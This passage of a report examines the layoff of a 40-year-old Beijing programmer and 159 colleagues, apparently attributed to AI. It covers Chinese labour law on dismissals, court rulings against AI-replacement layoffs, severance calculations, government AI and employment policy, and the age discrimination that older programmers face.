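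The Baidu figure also looks doubtful as a count of recent AI layoffs. *China's Tech Giants Spook a Generation of Workers With Job Cuts* (Xu and Zhang, 2025), an article in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, put Baidu's workforce at 35,900 at the end of 2024. A cut of nearly 10,000 since then would have removed more than a quarter of it. Xu and Zhang also found that Baidu's headcount had fallen for three years in a row, so the Daily Mirror may have added up several years of decline, much of it from before coding agents were useful.

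IANS also reports that the online retailer JD.com is planning about 12,000 job cuts. Fortune (2019) reported that JD.com was preparing to lay off as many as 12,000 people, about 8% of its staff, to reduce its losses as the economy slowed. The match may be a coincidence, or someone may have copied the seven-year-old number.

Large layoffs at these companies predate the current AI tools. In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, TechCentral's *Tencent, Alibaba are said to be readying swingeing job cuts* reported plans to cut tens of thousands of jobs at the two companies as they struggled with a government crackdown on internet firms. Nobody blamed AI for the cuts. One source thought Alibaba alone might cut 39,000 jobs.

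### AI-washing, and why China has no count

AI-washing means blaming AI for job cuts that a company made mainly for other reasons. An American company can gain from this because investors may welcome news that AI has made it more efficient, but rarely welcome news that it hired too many people or is losing customers.

Helhoski and VanderKnyff (2026), in *Meta to Cut 10% of Workforce in Latest AI-Driven Tech Layoffs*, count more than 92,000 layoffs at roughly 98 technology companies by late April 2026. They write that several big companies explicitly linked cuts to their investments in AI, including Amazon, which cut about 16,000 jobs in January 2026, and the payments company Block, which cut 4,000 people, or about 40% of its staff. These cuts don't necessarily mean that AI now does the work of those people, because a company may cut staff to pay for an investment in AI long before it gets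 any work out of the AI.

An outsider might suspect AI-washing if most of the cuts fell on jobs that AI does poorly, if the company had hired heavily a few years earlier and its sales then slowed, or if it quietly rehires for the same jobs. None of these signs is conclusive, because a company can have hired too many people and also have found that AI reduces the number it needs.

Counts of AI layoffs in the United States include whatever companies choose to say. The bank Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, as Fortune reported in December 2026 in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. That is about 5,000 a month. The true number could be lower because of AI-washing, or higher because some companies replace people with AI and never mention it. If C is the count, W the layoffs wrongly blamed on AI, and u the share of real AI layoffs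 that companies keep quiet about, the true number T is

T = (C − W) / (1 − u)

If half of Goldman's 208,000 cases are AI-washing (layoffs falsely blamed on AI) and companies hide no real cases, the true number is 104,000. If there is no AI-washing but companies hide half of the real cases, it is 416,000. Nobody knows the extent of AI-washing or hidden cases well enough to choose between these estimates.

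Chinese employers have much less reason to blame AI in public. Swezey (2026) reported on a worker at a Chinese technology company who refused a demotion after AI automated his job. The company fired him, and a court ruled against it. Reuters knew of at least three such rulings by June. An employer that blames AI for a layoff may therefore give its former staff an argument to use in court. This risk slightly weakens the third explanation of Fei's layoff, because AI would have been a poor public excuse in Beijing, though it could still have helped a manager persuade the board.

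China does not appear to have an equivalent of Goldman's count, and the same method would not work there. LatePost knew of no Chinese company that had publicly blamed AI for layoffs, so the count on 1 July 2026 would have been zero. With C and W both zero and u close to 100%, the formula comes close to dividing zero by zero, and almost any true number would be consistent with it. Company headcounts can't fill the gap, because they don't include the reasons for job cuts and can combine programmers with hypermarket staff. Local labour offices may have better information, because employers must report large layoffs to them, but no national tally by cause seems to be public.

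## Was it lawful to lay off 160 people this way?

The published facts do not show whether the layoff was lawful. Chan and Fu do not report whether the workers signed anything, or whether the employer first spoke to a trade union or the labour authority. Under Chinese law, the answer depends on both, and on the employer's reasons, which are unknown. A company can lawfully lay off 160 people, even for reasons closely related to AI. But if Fei's employer simply sent each of them a letter saying that AI now did the job, it very probably broke the law.

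The layoff falls under the Labour Contract Law, which China passed in 2007 and amended in 2012. The Chinese government also issued an opinion on AI and jobs in October 2026, too late for a layoff that happened by mid-July. Unlike most American employers, an employer in China can't end a contract at will. It needs the worker's agreement or one of the reasons in the law. Those reasons include misconduct, illness and poor performance, which would hardly apply to 160 people at once. That leaves three articles of the law, which China Justice Observer's *Labor Contract Law of China (2012)* prints in Chinese and English.

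### Three ways to end a contract

Article 36 lets an employer and a worker end the contract if both agree. The employer needs no reason and no notice, but if it proposed ending the contract, it must pay severance. Article 42 protects some people from layoffs, including pregnant women, workers on sick leave, and anyone with 15 years' service who is within five years of retirement. That protection covers only dismissals under Articles 40 and 41, so even these workers can sign an agreement to leave.

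Article 40(3), the objective-circumstances clause, lets an employer dismiss a worker without the worker's consent if the circumstances underlying the contract have changed so much that it can no longer be carried out. The employer must first try, and fail, to agree on a changed contract with the worker. It must also give 30 days' written notice or an extra month's pay, as well as severance.

Employers often fail to meet the requirement to negotiate changes to the contract. The In-House Lawyer's *Mass termination of employees in China for business reasons* warns that courts do not accept negotiations about leaving as negotiations about changing the contract. An employer that discusses only the size of the payoff, even over several meetings, has not met the requirement.

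Article 41 covers collective layoffs. It applies when an employer needs to cut 20 or more people, or a smaller number that makes up at least 10% of its staff. A cut of 160 is eight times the first threshold, so the unknown size of Fei's employer makes no difference here. The employer must have one of four grounds:

1. It is reorganising under the bankruptcy law.
2. It has serious difficulties in production or business.
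3. It is switching to other products, making a major technological innovation or changing how it does business, and it still needs to cut staff after changing the labour contracts.
4. Some other major change in the objective economic circumstances behind the contracts has made them impossible to perform.

"Major technological innovation" is therefore a permitted ground for layoffs, and adopting AI could in principle qualify. But an employer has to change people's contracts first, for example by moving programmers to other work, and can lay off only those it still can't use.

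The employer must explain the situation to the trade union or to all its staff 30 days in advance and listen to their opinions. It must then report its plan to the local labour authority. The statute does not require the authority to approve the plan, though Reuters wrote in its June article on quiet layoffs that the authority must. The statute uses the verb 报告, "report", and Chambers' *Employment 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers, also describes the step as reporting the plan.

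Reuters may have been describing how the rule works in practice. Davis Wright Tremaine (2009), an American law firm, found that for any layoff of more than 40 people, the city of Jinan asked for two copies of the plan, four copies of the workers' details, the union's opinion and financial statements. Dalian asked for the plan ten days before the layoff. These local rules are old and may have changed. But if officials can keep asking for more documents, they can delay a layoff even without the formal power to forbid it.

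Article 41 also limits the employer's choice of whom to lay off. The employer must give priority to keeping workers with long fixed-term or open-ended contracts, and those who are their family's only earner and support a child or an elderly relative. Workers can generally get an open-ended contract after ten years with an employer or after two fixed-term contracts in a row, so the rule tends to favour long service. A company that wanted to keep its youngest and lowest-paid programmers would have trouble justifying that under the article. An employer that hires again within six months must notify the people it laid off and prefer them to equally good candidates.

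Some of the 160 may have left in other ways. When a fixed-term contract expires, the employer usually owes severance but needs no further reason to let the worker go. Agency workers have their contract with the agency, which must employ them for at least two years and pay them the local minimum wage when it has no work for them.

### Why the two weeks prove nothing

Fei lost his job two weeks after his boss's question, but that timing alone doesn't establish a breach of either of the law's two 30-day rules. Those periods run from a formal notice or a formal explanation, and nobody has reported when, or whether, the employer gave one.

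| Route | Reason the employer needs | Warning it must give |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement (Article 36) | None | None |
| Objective-circumstances clause (Article 40(3)) | A major change that makes the contract impossible to perform | 30 days' written notice, or an extra month's pay |
| Collective layoff (Article 41) | One of the four grounds | 30 days, to the union or all staff, then a report to the labour authority |

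With a signed agreement, Fei could lawfully have left the next day. Under the objective-circumstances clause, his employer could have given him a month's pay instead of notice. Only the collective-layoff procedure has a waiting period that the employer can't shorten by paying, and even then the employer may explain its plans to the union instead of the whole staff. It could have done so weeks before the boss spoke to Fei, and an ordinary programmer might not have heard about it. "Laid off" may also refer to the day Fei got the news, with his contract ending a month later.

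The document that Fei signed or received would probably show which route the employer took. If all 160 workers signed agreements, the only thing left to dispute may be whether the company paid what it promised. Agreements seem the most likely route because the employer wouldn't have to prove any reason for the layoffs, but this is a guess.

### The workers who went to court

In three published cases, a Chinese worker who lost a job to AI challenged the dismissal and won. All three employers relied on the objective-circumstances clause or a very similar argument. Caixin's *Chinese Courts Rule Companies Cannot Fire Workers Simply to Replace Them* (2026) explains that a labour dispute in China must go to arbitration before either side can sue, so a worker may have to win three times.

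The Beijing case matters most for Fei because it was decided under the rules of his own city. A technology company hired a man surnamed Liu in July 2009 to collect map data by hand. In early 2024 it switched to AI-led automated collection and closed his department, which made navigation products. It dismissed him at the end of that year under Article 40(3). Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, reports that the arbitration panel ruled for Liu and that two courts then rejected the company's challenges. Beijing's labour bureau published the case on 26 December 2025 as one of its ten typical disputes of the year.

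The panel used a definition that Beijing's high court and arbitration commission had issued in April 2024, summarised in Beijing Daily's *员工因岗位被AI替代遭解雇* (2025). The change must have been unforeseeable to both sides when they signed the contract, and it must make the main terms impossible to carry out or grossly unfair to continue. Examples include natural disasters and changes in law or policy that force a company to move or stop production. The company had chosen to adopt AI in order to compete, so the panel found that its decision was foreseeable and within its control. By dismissing Liu, it had pushed an ordinary business risk onto him. The company also could not prove that it had discussed a changed contract with him.

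The appeal court went a little further and held that companies should expect market changes and technological development as part of normal business, according to L&E Global (2026), an alliance of employment law firms.

The only published figure for Liu's award is 791,815 yuan, from a weak source, Leodex's *Beijing rules AI automation cannot justify mass layoffs, orders compensation*. The sum is plausible because double severance for about fifteen and a half years would imply a salary of roughly 25,000 yuan a month.

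In Hangzhou, a man surnamed Zhou supervised quality at a financial technology company, where he checked the answers that AI models gave to users. In early 2025 the company proposed to move him to a lower-level job and cut his pay from 25,000 to 15,000 yuan a month. When he refused, the company dismissed him. Pak (2026) reports in *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* that the company said AI had disrupted his role and that it needed fewer staff. Zhou won at arbitration, the company sued and lost in the district court, and the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld that judgment. The court published the case on 28 April 2026.

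The court gave two main reasons. First, the company was not shrinking or in financial trouble, and nothing made Zhou's contract impossible to perform. Second, a job with a 40% pay cut was not a reasonable alternative. Sixth Tone's *AI Took His Job. A Chinese Court Awarded Him $38,000* puts his compensation at more than 260,000 yuan, including some related losses. *Chinese court rules firms can't lay off workers on AI grounds* (Swezey, 2026) reports that the court added, in a separate statement on the case, that companies can't unilaterally lay off workers or cut their salaries because of technological progress.

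Wei, the graphic designer in Guangzhou, came closest to losing his case. His employer introduced an AI drawing system, abolished his post after more than three years and created a new one for designers who handle whole projects. China National Radio's *公司以“AI替岗”裁员* (2026) reports that the employer paid him 41,000 yuan, about 33,000 in severance and 8,000 in place of notice. The arbitrators found nothing unlawful and rejected his claim, according to China Youth Daily's *公司以“AI替岗”为由裁员* (2026). Two courts then disagreed and awarded him another 35,000 yuan, roughly as much as the severance he had already received.

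The company said it had offered Wei the new design post orally, but it had no evidence of this. Wei said he would have taken the post. The company had not trained him to work with AI, and the only discussion with him that it could prove was about money for leaving.

Guangzhou's court publicised the case in June 2026, but the judgment may be older. Sixth Tone and Wang (2026), in *Chinese courts rule AI-driven layoffs and pay cuts illegal*, both mention a 2024 case from the same city about a graphic designer who lost his job to AI. If that designer was Wei, the June reports presented an old ruling as new.

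Wei's judge, Chen Shiyuan, left open the possibility that employers could win some cases. She told China National Radio that no single answer covers every case of AI replacing a job. A court has to ask whether the technology's advance in that industry and job was irresistible, unforeseeable and beyond the employer's reasonable control. It must also ask whether the old work has disappeared for good, and whether training or a transfer could have kept the contract going. An employer whose rivals all switched to AI within a few months might argue that it had no real choice, but none of the three employers persuaded a court that this was true of them.

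An employer in Shanghai did win a similar dispute, though it involved ordinary software rather than AI. A retailer had employed a data analyst surnamed Gui since 2004. In 2016 it introduced a system for managing its stores' business records that removed most of his manual work, and in January 2017 it abolished his post. It repeatedly offered him a store management job at the same rank and pay, with training. He refused, and the company dismissed him in May 2017 with severance and an extra month's pay. The court accepted that the circumstances had changed and held the dismissal lawful. L&E Global describes Shanghai's courts as slightly more lenient than others on this point.

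The clearest practical difference between Gui's case and the other three is the offer of another job. Gui's employer could prove that it had offered him an equal job, while Zhou was offered a much worse one and neither Liu's nor Wei's employer could prove a proper offer. But Gui's employer would probably have lost under Beijing's definition anyway, because it chose to install the software.

In *Beijing Labor Arbitration Case Declares AI-Driven Layoffs to Be Illegal* (Zhang, 2025), Qi Bin, a partner at a Shanghai law firm, says that when employers and workers signed their contracts, neither could have foreseen what AI would do to jobs. Qi has a point about Liu, since hardly anyone in 2009 planned for AI that would take over map-making. But the appeal court's more general answer still works, because a technology company in 2009 certainly knew that new technology might make some of its jobs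 obsolete. Even if Qi is right about foreseeability, the company chose when to switch and what to offer its staff.

### Do the rulings protect 160 people at once?

The court rulings on AI replacement protect the laid-off workers less than the headlines suggest. Each judgment concerned one person's dismissal, although *Fired over AI, vindicated by court* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, says judges have repeatedly refused to accept AI replacement as a reason for mass layoffs. Liu's case is the closest to Fei's because his whole department closed, but the panel decided only whether the company could dismiss him under Article 40(3).

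The main argument against the three employers was that they had adopted AI by choice. That nearly defeats an employer's case under Article 40(3), but it is no objection under the third ground of Article 41, because companies that make major technological innovations nearly always choose to. Chen Shiyuan told China National Radio that the "objective circumstances" in Article 40(3) exclude the situations covered by the rules on collective layoffs. So the reasoning that prevents an employer with a new AI system from using Article 40(3) suggests that Article 41 is the relevant provision.

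The courts' objections to how employers treated their staff apply beyond these cases. An employer that uses the third ground has to change contracts before it cuts jobs. If Fei's employer offered its programmers only a payoff, it would have the same problem as Wei's employer. Fei's employer would also have to show that it explained its plans 30 days ahead and reported them. CBL Translations, which publishes Chinese laws in English, lists failure to explain or report such plans among the most common faults in mass layoffs.

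None of the three rulings settles what makes a technological innovation "major". A factory that replaced its assembly line with robots would be an easy case, but a software company that bought its programmers subscriptions to an AI coding agent would be harder to classify, especially if people still had to check the agent's work. China Briefing's *Properly Handling Mass Layoffs in China* warns that most of the grounds for mass layoffs are vague and that courts in different parts of the country may interpret them very differently.

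The boss's word "soon" would be a problem for the employer here. A company that cuts jobs because it expects AI to do the work next year has not yet made the innovation, and would struggle to show that it had already tried to adapt its staffing to the change. If it was short of money, the second ground might suit it better. Zhou's court treated business trouble as a better reason for dismissal than AI's cost advantage. The company would still have to show serious difficulties, and one disappointing quarter might not be enough.

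For the same reasons, the three rulings don't establish that Fei's layoff was illegal. They would help him a great deal if his employer dismissed him individually because of AI, less if it carried out a collective layoff properly, and hardly at all if he signed an agreement.

### What a programmer would receive

Severance under Article 47 is one month's pay for each year of service. Any remaining part of a year counts as a full year if it is six months or more, and earns half a month's pay if it is shorter. "One month's pay" means the worker's average monthly pay over the last 12 months. If the dismissal is unlawful, the worker can ask for the job back or take double severance.

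Suppose a programmer has worked for a company for eight years and earns 30,000 yuan a month. Fei's own pay and length of service are unknown.

Lawful: 8 × 30,000 = 240,000 yuan

Unlawful: 2 × 240,000 = 480,000 yuan

An employer that used Article 40(3) lawfully but without notice would owe another 30,000 yuan, for a total of 270,000. An employer that has already paid the ordinary severance and then loses in court normally owes only the difference, as Wei's employer did.

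The law caps severance for high earners. If someone earns more than three times the local average wage, the calculation uses three times the average instead of the actual salary, and it counts no more than 12 years of service. The cap would affect our programmer only if Beijing's average wage were below 10,000 yuan a month. The average is almost certainly higher, so the 240,000 yuan figure should not change.

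Better-paid colleagues could lose a lot of money because of the cap. The next table uses an illustrative average wage of 12,000 yuan, which puts the threshold at 36,000 yuan.

| Monthly pay | Years of service | Lawful layoff | Unlawful dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 8 | 240,000 | 480,000 |
| 45,000 | 8 | 288,000 | 576,000 |
| 35,000 | 18 | 630,000 | 1,260,000 |
| 45,000 | 18 | 432,000 | 864,000 |

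In the last two rows, the programmer on 45,000 yuan gets about 200,000 yuan less than the one on 35,000 after the same 18 years, because the 12-year limit applies only to people paid above the threshold. A pay rise shortly before a layoff could therefore cost a long-serving engineer a lot of money.

### A strong law that workers have to enforce

Guang Li, a specialist in Chinese employment law at Taylor Wessing in Munich, told Michigan Public that China's rules are to some extent even more protective than those in Germany, the rest of Europe and the United States. Eli Friedman, a professor at Cornell University who studies labour in China, told the same reporters that the state lacks the capacity "or, frankly, the interest" to enforce its own laws rigorously.

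Li and Friedman can both be right, since Li was describing the rules and Friedman was describing what happens to them in practice. The rules leave much of the work of enforcement to the person who has just lost a job. Liu's employer dismissed him at the end of 2024, and his award became public a year later. More than a year passed between Zhou's demotion offer and the publication of his victory. Wei had to continue his case after the arbitrators ruled against him, and the sum involved was 35,000 yuan.

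An employer can take this into account. Suppose all 160 workers were like the programmer with eight years' service. Lawful severance would cost 38.4 million yuan. If the dismissals were unlawful and everyone claimed and won, the bill would double to 76.8 million. But if only one in ten claimed and won, the company would pay 3.84 million more than the lawful amount, an increase of 10%. A manager who expected most people not to claim might think that was worth paying to skip the consultation.

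The worker faces a different calculation. Suppose the company offers our programmer 270,000 yuan to sign at once. If he refuses, he has an even chance of winning 480,000 and otherwise gets the ordinary 240,000. That averages 360,000 before legal costs, so he should refuse if he can afford to wait, though someone with a mortgage and no salary may not be able to.

Workers have the right to ask for their jobs back, but under Article 48 the employer can pay compensation instead if the contract can no longer be performed. A company that has closed a whole department will usually argue that the contract can't be performed.

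More people seem to be taking labour disputes to court. Hangzhou's courts handled 12,359 in 2025, 62% more than the year before, according to a court white paper cited by Sixth Tone, though only some involved AI. Zhou's lawyer, Jiang Xiaotong, told The Star that workers have become far more willing to go to court now that Zhou's case is a model for others. Chinese judgments don't generally bind other courts, but the case's official label as a model gives a worker something persuasive to show an arbitrator.

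But the published victories are a poor guide to a worker's chances. Courts and labour bureaus chose these cases to send employers a message, and a worker who accepted the first offer, or gave up after losing at arbitration as Wei did, would not be among them.

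## What does the Chinese government ask of employers who adopt AI?

The Chinese government wants companies to adopt AI quickly without putting large numbers of people out of work. It mostly encouraged employers like Fei's to pursue both goals rather than requiring them to, and the binding rules were still the ones on dismissals and layoffs. In October 2026 the government published its first policy document devoted to AI and jobs, but it assigned more tasks to officials than to companies.

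### The push to adopt AI

AI Plus is the Chinese government's programme to spread AI through the whole economy. The State Council, China's cabinet, set it out in August 2025 in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). Under the plan, the "penetration rate" of smart terminals and AI agents should pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

These targets are not shares of companies. *The Political Limits of China's AI Diffusion Ambitions* (Scanlon, 2026) describes them as rates of AI adoption across key sectors, but they cover smart terminals, which include phones, cars, home devices and wearables. The State Council did not explain how to calculate the rate. A city could get closer to 70% because its residents bought new phones, even if no company changed how it works.

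The programme lists software first among the service industries where AI agents should spread widely. The State Council also wants software firms to rework their products and services around AI. So when Fei's boss asked whether AI could soon do the coding, the boss was considering something the government wanted such companies to try.

AI Plus offers public funding and government purchasing to companies that adopt AI, and it has no penalty for those that adopt it slowly. Local governments add pressure with their own targets. 重庆市人民政府办公厅's *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025) sets a faster schedule for the city of Chongqing, with targets of over 70% by 2026 and over 80% by 2027.

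Adoption is rising, but estimates of its extent differ. Chan and Fu cite the market research firm IDC, which found that 47.5% of Chinese industrial companies said they used AI models and agents in 2025, up from 9.6% in 2024. According to the lower official figure in Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026), more than 30% of manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan had adopted AI technologies by the end of 2025.

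One would expect the official figure to be higher, since "AI technologies" is a broader category than models and agents. IDC may have surveyed more advanced companies, or counted companies as users when only a few staff were trying out a chatbot. A fivefold rise in one year is probably exaggerated. Neither figure covers software companies.

### The June employment plan

On 17 June 2026, the State Council published a plan for employment up to 2030. Its minimum aim is to prevent large-scale unemployment, according to 新华网's *国务院印发《实施就业优先战略“十五五”规划》* (2026), and one of its nine tasks is to improve monitoring and early warning.

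According to an AI-generated summary published by Caixin Global, the government will track which jobs AI creates and displaces, how widely companies use it, and which skills they need. The summary also says officials must weigh the effect on jobs when they approve major projects, and "exercise caution" with policies that would clearly reduce employment. Ouyang Jun, a professor, called this a very significant signal but warned that it could conflict with other policy goals.

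The plan drops the previous plan's target of 55 million new urban jobs over five years but keeps a 5.5% ceiling on the average urban unemployment rate. A layoff of 160 people is too small to move that average, so the government could meet its target while thousands of companies did what Fei's employer did.

According to Caixin Global, another of the plan's targets is for labour productivity to grow faster than the economy. This has an odd consequence, because

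employment = total output ÷ output per worker

If output grows by 4.5% in a year and output per worker grows by 5%, employment falls by about 0.5% (1.045 / 1.05 ≈ 0.995). In a country with a shrinking working-age population, retirements could account for the whole decline without leaving anyone unemployed. The plan is mainly about keeping unemployment low, which is a different goal from keeping the number of jobs up.

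The same plan also calls for wider use of AI. *未来5年就业优先怎么干？* (张, 2026) quotes the plan's instructions to carry out AI Plus in depth, strengthen AI's job-creating effects and help small companies find cheap ways to upgrade. The government hopes that new kinds of work will employ the people AI displaces.

### Opinion No. 29

The October document is opinion No. 29 of the State Council's General Office, which issues policy documents for the cabinet. An "opinion" here is guidance to ministries and local governments, not a court opinion. It is dated 16 October and was published on 23 October. The full Chinese text, in 凤凰网's *国务院办公厅发文：减缓人工智能应用就业替代影响* (2026), has 18 numbered points, and the first again calls for carrying out AI Plus in depth.

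Point 6 is about slowing the replacement of workers. AI should be used first in jobs that are dangerous or short of labour, and its spread through labour-intensive industries should be careful in scope, intensity and pace. Point 6 also encourages companies to explore an "unemployment buffer period", in which they tell affected workers before introducing AI on a large scale and help them move to other roles.

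Economic Daily's *AI时代如何平衡创新和就业* (2026) notes that the term "buffer period" had never appeared in a national policy document before. The opinion does not set the length of the period or the pay during it, according to the Beijing News article *国务院部署应对AI替岗，劳动者转型能获得什么政策支持？* (2026). The article describes a Guangdong woman surnamed Guo, who translated and checked subtitles for short dramas until her company gave all of that work to AI. She negotiated one more month of work while she looked for another job. She did this without any policy, and a company could presumably offer the same month today and call it a buffer period.

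Point 7 sets up employment risk assessments. Officials must review AI projects in fields that businesses need permission to enter. If such a project could cause a large shock to employment, the reviewers must assess that risk at the same time, and government departments must arrange help for workers who have to change jobs. For other AI projects, assessment depends on local circumstances.

The idea goes back to AI Plus, although one English version obscures this. In the translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the government is to strengthen "the application of AI in employment risk assessment", which implies that AI would do the assessing. Scanlon quotes the same line as a call to assess the employment risks of AI applications. The opinion's wording strongly suggests that Scanlon's version is right.

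Point 12 covers people who have lost their jobs. Those who qualify should get careers advice, training, job recommendations and help starting a business, and insured workers should get their unemployment benefit in full and on time. Both promises apply "according to the rules", so the point seems to add no new benefit. The Beijing News explains that under existing law, a claimant must have paid into unemployment insurance for at least a year, lost the job involuntarily, registered as unemployed and be looking for work.

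| Measure | Who has to act | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer period (point 6) | Companies | Encouraged |
| Careful pace in labour-intensive industries (point 6) | Not specified | General instruction, with no numbers |
| Assessment of projects that need permission (point 7) | Reviewing authorities | Instruction to officials |
| Assessment of other projects (point 7) | Not specified | As circumstances allow |
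| Help and benefits for displaced workers (point 12) | Government departments | Under existing rules |
| Pay, rest and safety at work (point 13) | Officials urge companies to comply | Already law |

The opinion contains no penalties. 虎嗅网's legal commentary *人工智能就业风险审查* (2026) stresses that the opinion is neither a law nor an administrative regulation, and that it doesn't define a "large" shock to employment or explain how to measure one. The commentary predicts that ministries and local governments will turn the assessments into a practical compliance duty within a year or two, and advises companies to start keeping records of how their AI projects affect jobs.

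Some local governments had started earlier. In September 2026 the province of Jiangsu told its officials to explore buffer periods and a minimum share of human work in labour-intensive industries, but it did not publish a figure for that share. Tiantai, a county in Zhejiang province, had assessed 13 major projects by the end of November 2025. According to the Beijing News, developers there submit their own assessments, the labour department checks them, and outside experts join in if necessary. Although the system mostly relies on encouragement, an assessment can delay a project. Tiantai postponed a software platform for managing electricity supplies partly because it would do too little for local employment.

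### What would have changed for Fei?

If AI had no part in the layoff, the opinion would have made almost no difference, because the buffer period applies only when a company introduces AI on a large scale. An employer that closed a product because of falling sales could have complied fully with the opinion and still laid off 160 people on the same day.

If AI was the reason for the layoffs, the main difference would have been that the employer told staff when it began introducing the tools, probably months before it chose whom to lay off. Fei might have heard which jobs were going to change, by when, and what other work he could apply for. Instead, the only sign anyone has reported was a question from his boss.

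The risk assessment would probably have made no difference even then. A software company doesn't normally need permission to enter a new field when it buys its programmers an AI coding agent, so officials would have had no review to add an assessment to.

A generous buffer is also expensive. Suppose the company had kept all 160 people for three extra months, at the 30,000 yuan a month of the earlier severance example:

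160 × 3 × 30,000 = 14.4 million yuan

That would come on top of 38.4 million yuan in severance. The company would get some work in return, but a competitor that skipped the buffer would save most of the money without breaking any rules.

Employers that follow the opinion could also face legal trouble, because a letter warning staff that AI will take over their work could help those staff in court as much as blaming AI for a layoff would. The risk is mainly for employers that send the letter and then offer staff nothing. According to 虎嗅网, the existing court cases show the same problem, because an employer that admits to replacing people with AI is more likely to lose than one that calls the same cut a reorganisation or blames poor performance.

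The commentary also describes a kind of job loss that is hard to detect. If AI lets three people do the work of ten, seven lose their jobs although the position still exists. A judge who asks whether the position has disappeared will find that it hasn't, and an assessment that relies on what companies declare may also miss the cut. This is the most likely kind of job loss for programmers, because in 2026 AI could do much of their coding but not their whole job.

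Helping workers change roles is useful only if there are enough roles for them to move into. Yuchen, a customer service worker at JD.com with nearly ten years' experience, became an AI trainer and now corrects the answers of the system that might have replaced him. JD.com told the Beijing News that thousands of its customer service staff have moved into upgraded jobs. But it also plans to train 700,000 front-line workers to look after robots, and 虎嗅网 puts the number of robot maintenance jobs at about 10,000, or one for every 70 trainees.

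### Are programmers "labour-intensive"?

The opinion's strongest caution is about labour-intensive industries, which it doesn't define. Officials almost certainly don't mean software companies, although one could claim the label because it owns little machinery and salaries may be its largest cost. The June plan lists labour-intensive industries separately from services and emerging fields, and AI Plus names software as a place where agents should spread.

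The authorities have intervened where AI threatened the jobs of many drivers and couriers. Taxi drivers in Wuhan petitioned against Baidu's robotaxis in mid-2024, and Scanlon writes that the authorities then froze approvals for new vehicles and new cities for several months. An industry representative told her that Meituan had limited its use of driverless delivery vehicles because the government pressed it to protect its couriers.

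Scanlon argues from such cases that concern for jobs may slow the spread of AI in China more than many people in Washington assume. That is plausible for robotaxis, which need permits and compete with workers who can petition a city government. The argument is weaker for coding agents, because a company can start using them without anyone's approval, and 160 programmers losing their jobs threatens public order less than a city's taxi drivers losing theirs.

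### Three economists

Eswar Prasad, an economist at Cornell University, told Chan and Fu that AI would probably raise productivity across the Chinese economy but "could have a severe disruptive effect on employment" and so harm social stability. He also doubts that China's technology industries, however innovative, will create many new jobs. If he is right, the weakest part of the government's policy is its hope that new jobs will absorb displaced workers.

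Xuenan Cao, a professor at San Francisco Bay University who studies technology and society, is less worried. By 2050 China is likely to have fewer than two working-age adults for each retired person. Cao told Chan and Fu that automation could partly make up for the missing workers. The plan's productivity target fits that view, since output can keep growing with fewer workers only if each produces more.

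Prasad and Cao can both be right, because they are talking about different decades. A labour shortage in 2050, when Fei will be 64, would not help a 40-year-old looking for work in 2026, and it may be a shortage of nurses rather than programmers.

Cai Fang, one of China's best-known labour economists, wrote in *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?* in July 2024 that the people who get the new, more skilled jobs are usually not the ones who lost the old jobs, and may not even belong to the same generation. He expected AI to make the wait between jobs longer. According to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs*, he told the 2026 Bund Summit that the effect on employment was highly uncertain, but that China should prepare its institutions before it feels the effect.

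Cai believes AI should replace workers no faster than they can retrain, and the buffer period is a modest attempt at that. His larger proposals go well beyond the opinion. In 2024 he wanted a welfare system open to everyone, arguing that it was becoming impossible to tell who was out of work by choice. By February 2026, Scanlon reports, he was urging the government to explore a universal basic income. Point 12 still requires displaced workers to show that they qualify. Fei, who described himself as on a career break, might have to prove that he is looking for a job.

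## What work can a laid-off programmer find?

When the AP published its story in August 2026, Fei was still working out what to do next. He told Chan and Fu he hoped his short videos about ordinary people's lives might help others, but they did not earn him a living.

There is no news of his colleagues, so the best evidence comes from people in similar positions. A 40-year-old programmer in China could probably find some paid work in 2026, but many employers would think him too old, and the new job might well pay less.

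### The age limit

Fei is 40, and many Chinese technology companies lose interest in applicants at 35. Chinese workers call this the "curse of 35". According to Wang in *Why turning 35 feels like a career ‘death sentence’*, the phrase started on social media and described technology workers' risk of losing their jobs at that age.

Employers mostly worry about older applicants' cost and stamina. The recruitment website Zhaopin said in China Daily that companies may prefer younger candidates because they have more energy and cost less. Cheng Yang, a Beijing lawyer, said older workers may need higher wages, healthcare and benefits. Employers also tend to think older people adapt more slowly to new technology and won't work as many hours.

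Luo, Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Age Discrimination in Hiring*, studied 7.7 million advertisements on the recruitment site 51job. Employers stated an age range in 47.8% of them, asking for an average age of 28.8. The upper limits cluster at 35, 40 and 45. Programmers don't suddenly become less productive at 35, so Luo and colleagues attribute the limits more to habit in personnel departments than to falling productivity.

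Age limits were more common at the largest companies and in advertisements that stressed hard work under pressure, and less common for highly skilled jobs. Most of the variation came from the habits of individual companies, which is a reason to apply widely. Advertisements that excluded people over 40 got 41.8% fewer applications from people in their forties than similar ones without a limit, and 24.7% fewer from people in their thirties, who were still eligible.

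These advertisements date from late 2018 and early 2019, and no newer count of this size seems to exist. The clearest recent change is in government jobs, whose age limit of 35 had long set the example for other employers. The Star's *China bids to break job market ‘curse of 35’* (2025) reports that the central government raised its limit to 38 for most applicants, and to 43 for people with new master's degrees or doctorates. Fei is two years over the general limit, so he would need a new postgraduate degree to be eligible.

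The law on age limits is unsettled. Luo and colleagues write that employers can legally state an age range, while CBL Translations' *China’s emerging law against age discrimination* argues that the courts can already forbid it. The employment statute bans discrimination on grounds that include ethnicity, race, sex and religion. Early drafts also listed age, but legislators removed it. In 2022 the Supreme People's Court published a guiding case that treats the list as open to other grounds and includes age among the traits employers may not use when irrelevant to the job. The case was about a woman a company rejected because of where she came from, so the remark about age did not decide the outcome.

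Courts in Guangdong have ruled both ways on age limits at work. One accepted a company's rule that managers must step down at a certain age, and another rejected a limit of 45 for bus drivers because the local authority allowed them to drive until 60. A programmer who sued over a rejected job application would also have to show that age was the reason, which is hard if the employer never mentioned it.

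### Are older workers back in demand?

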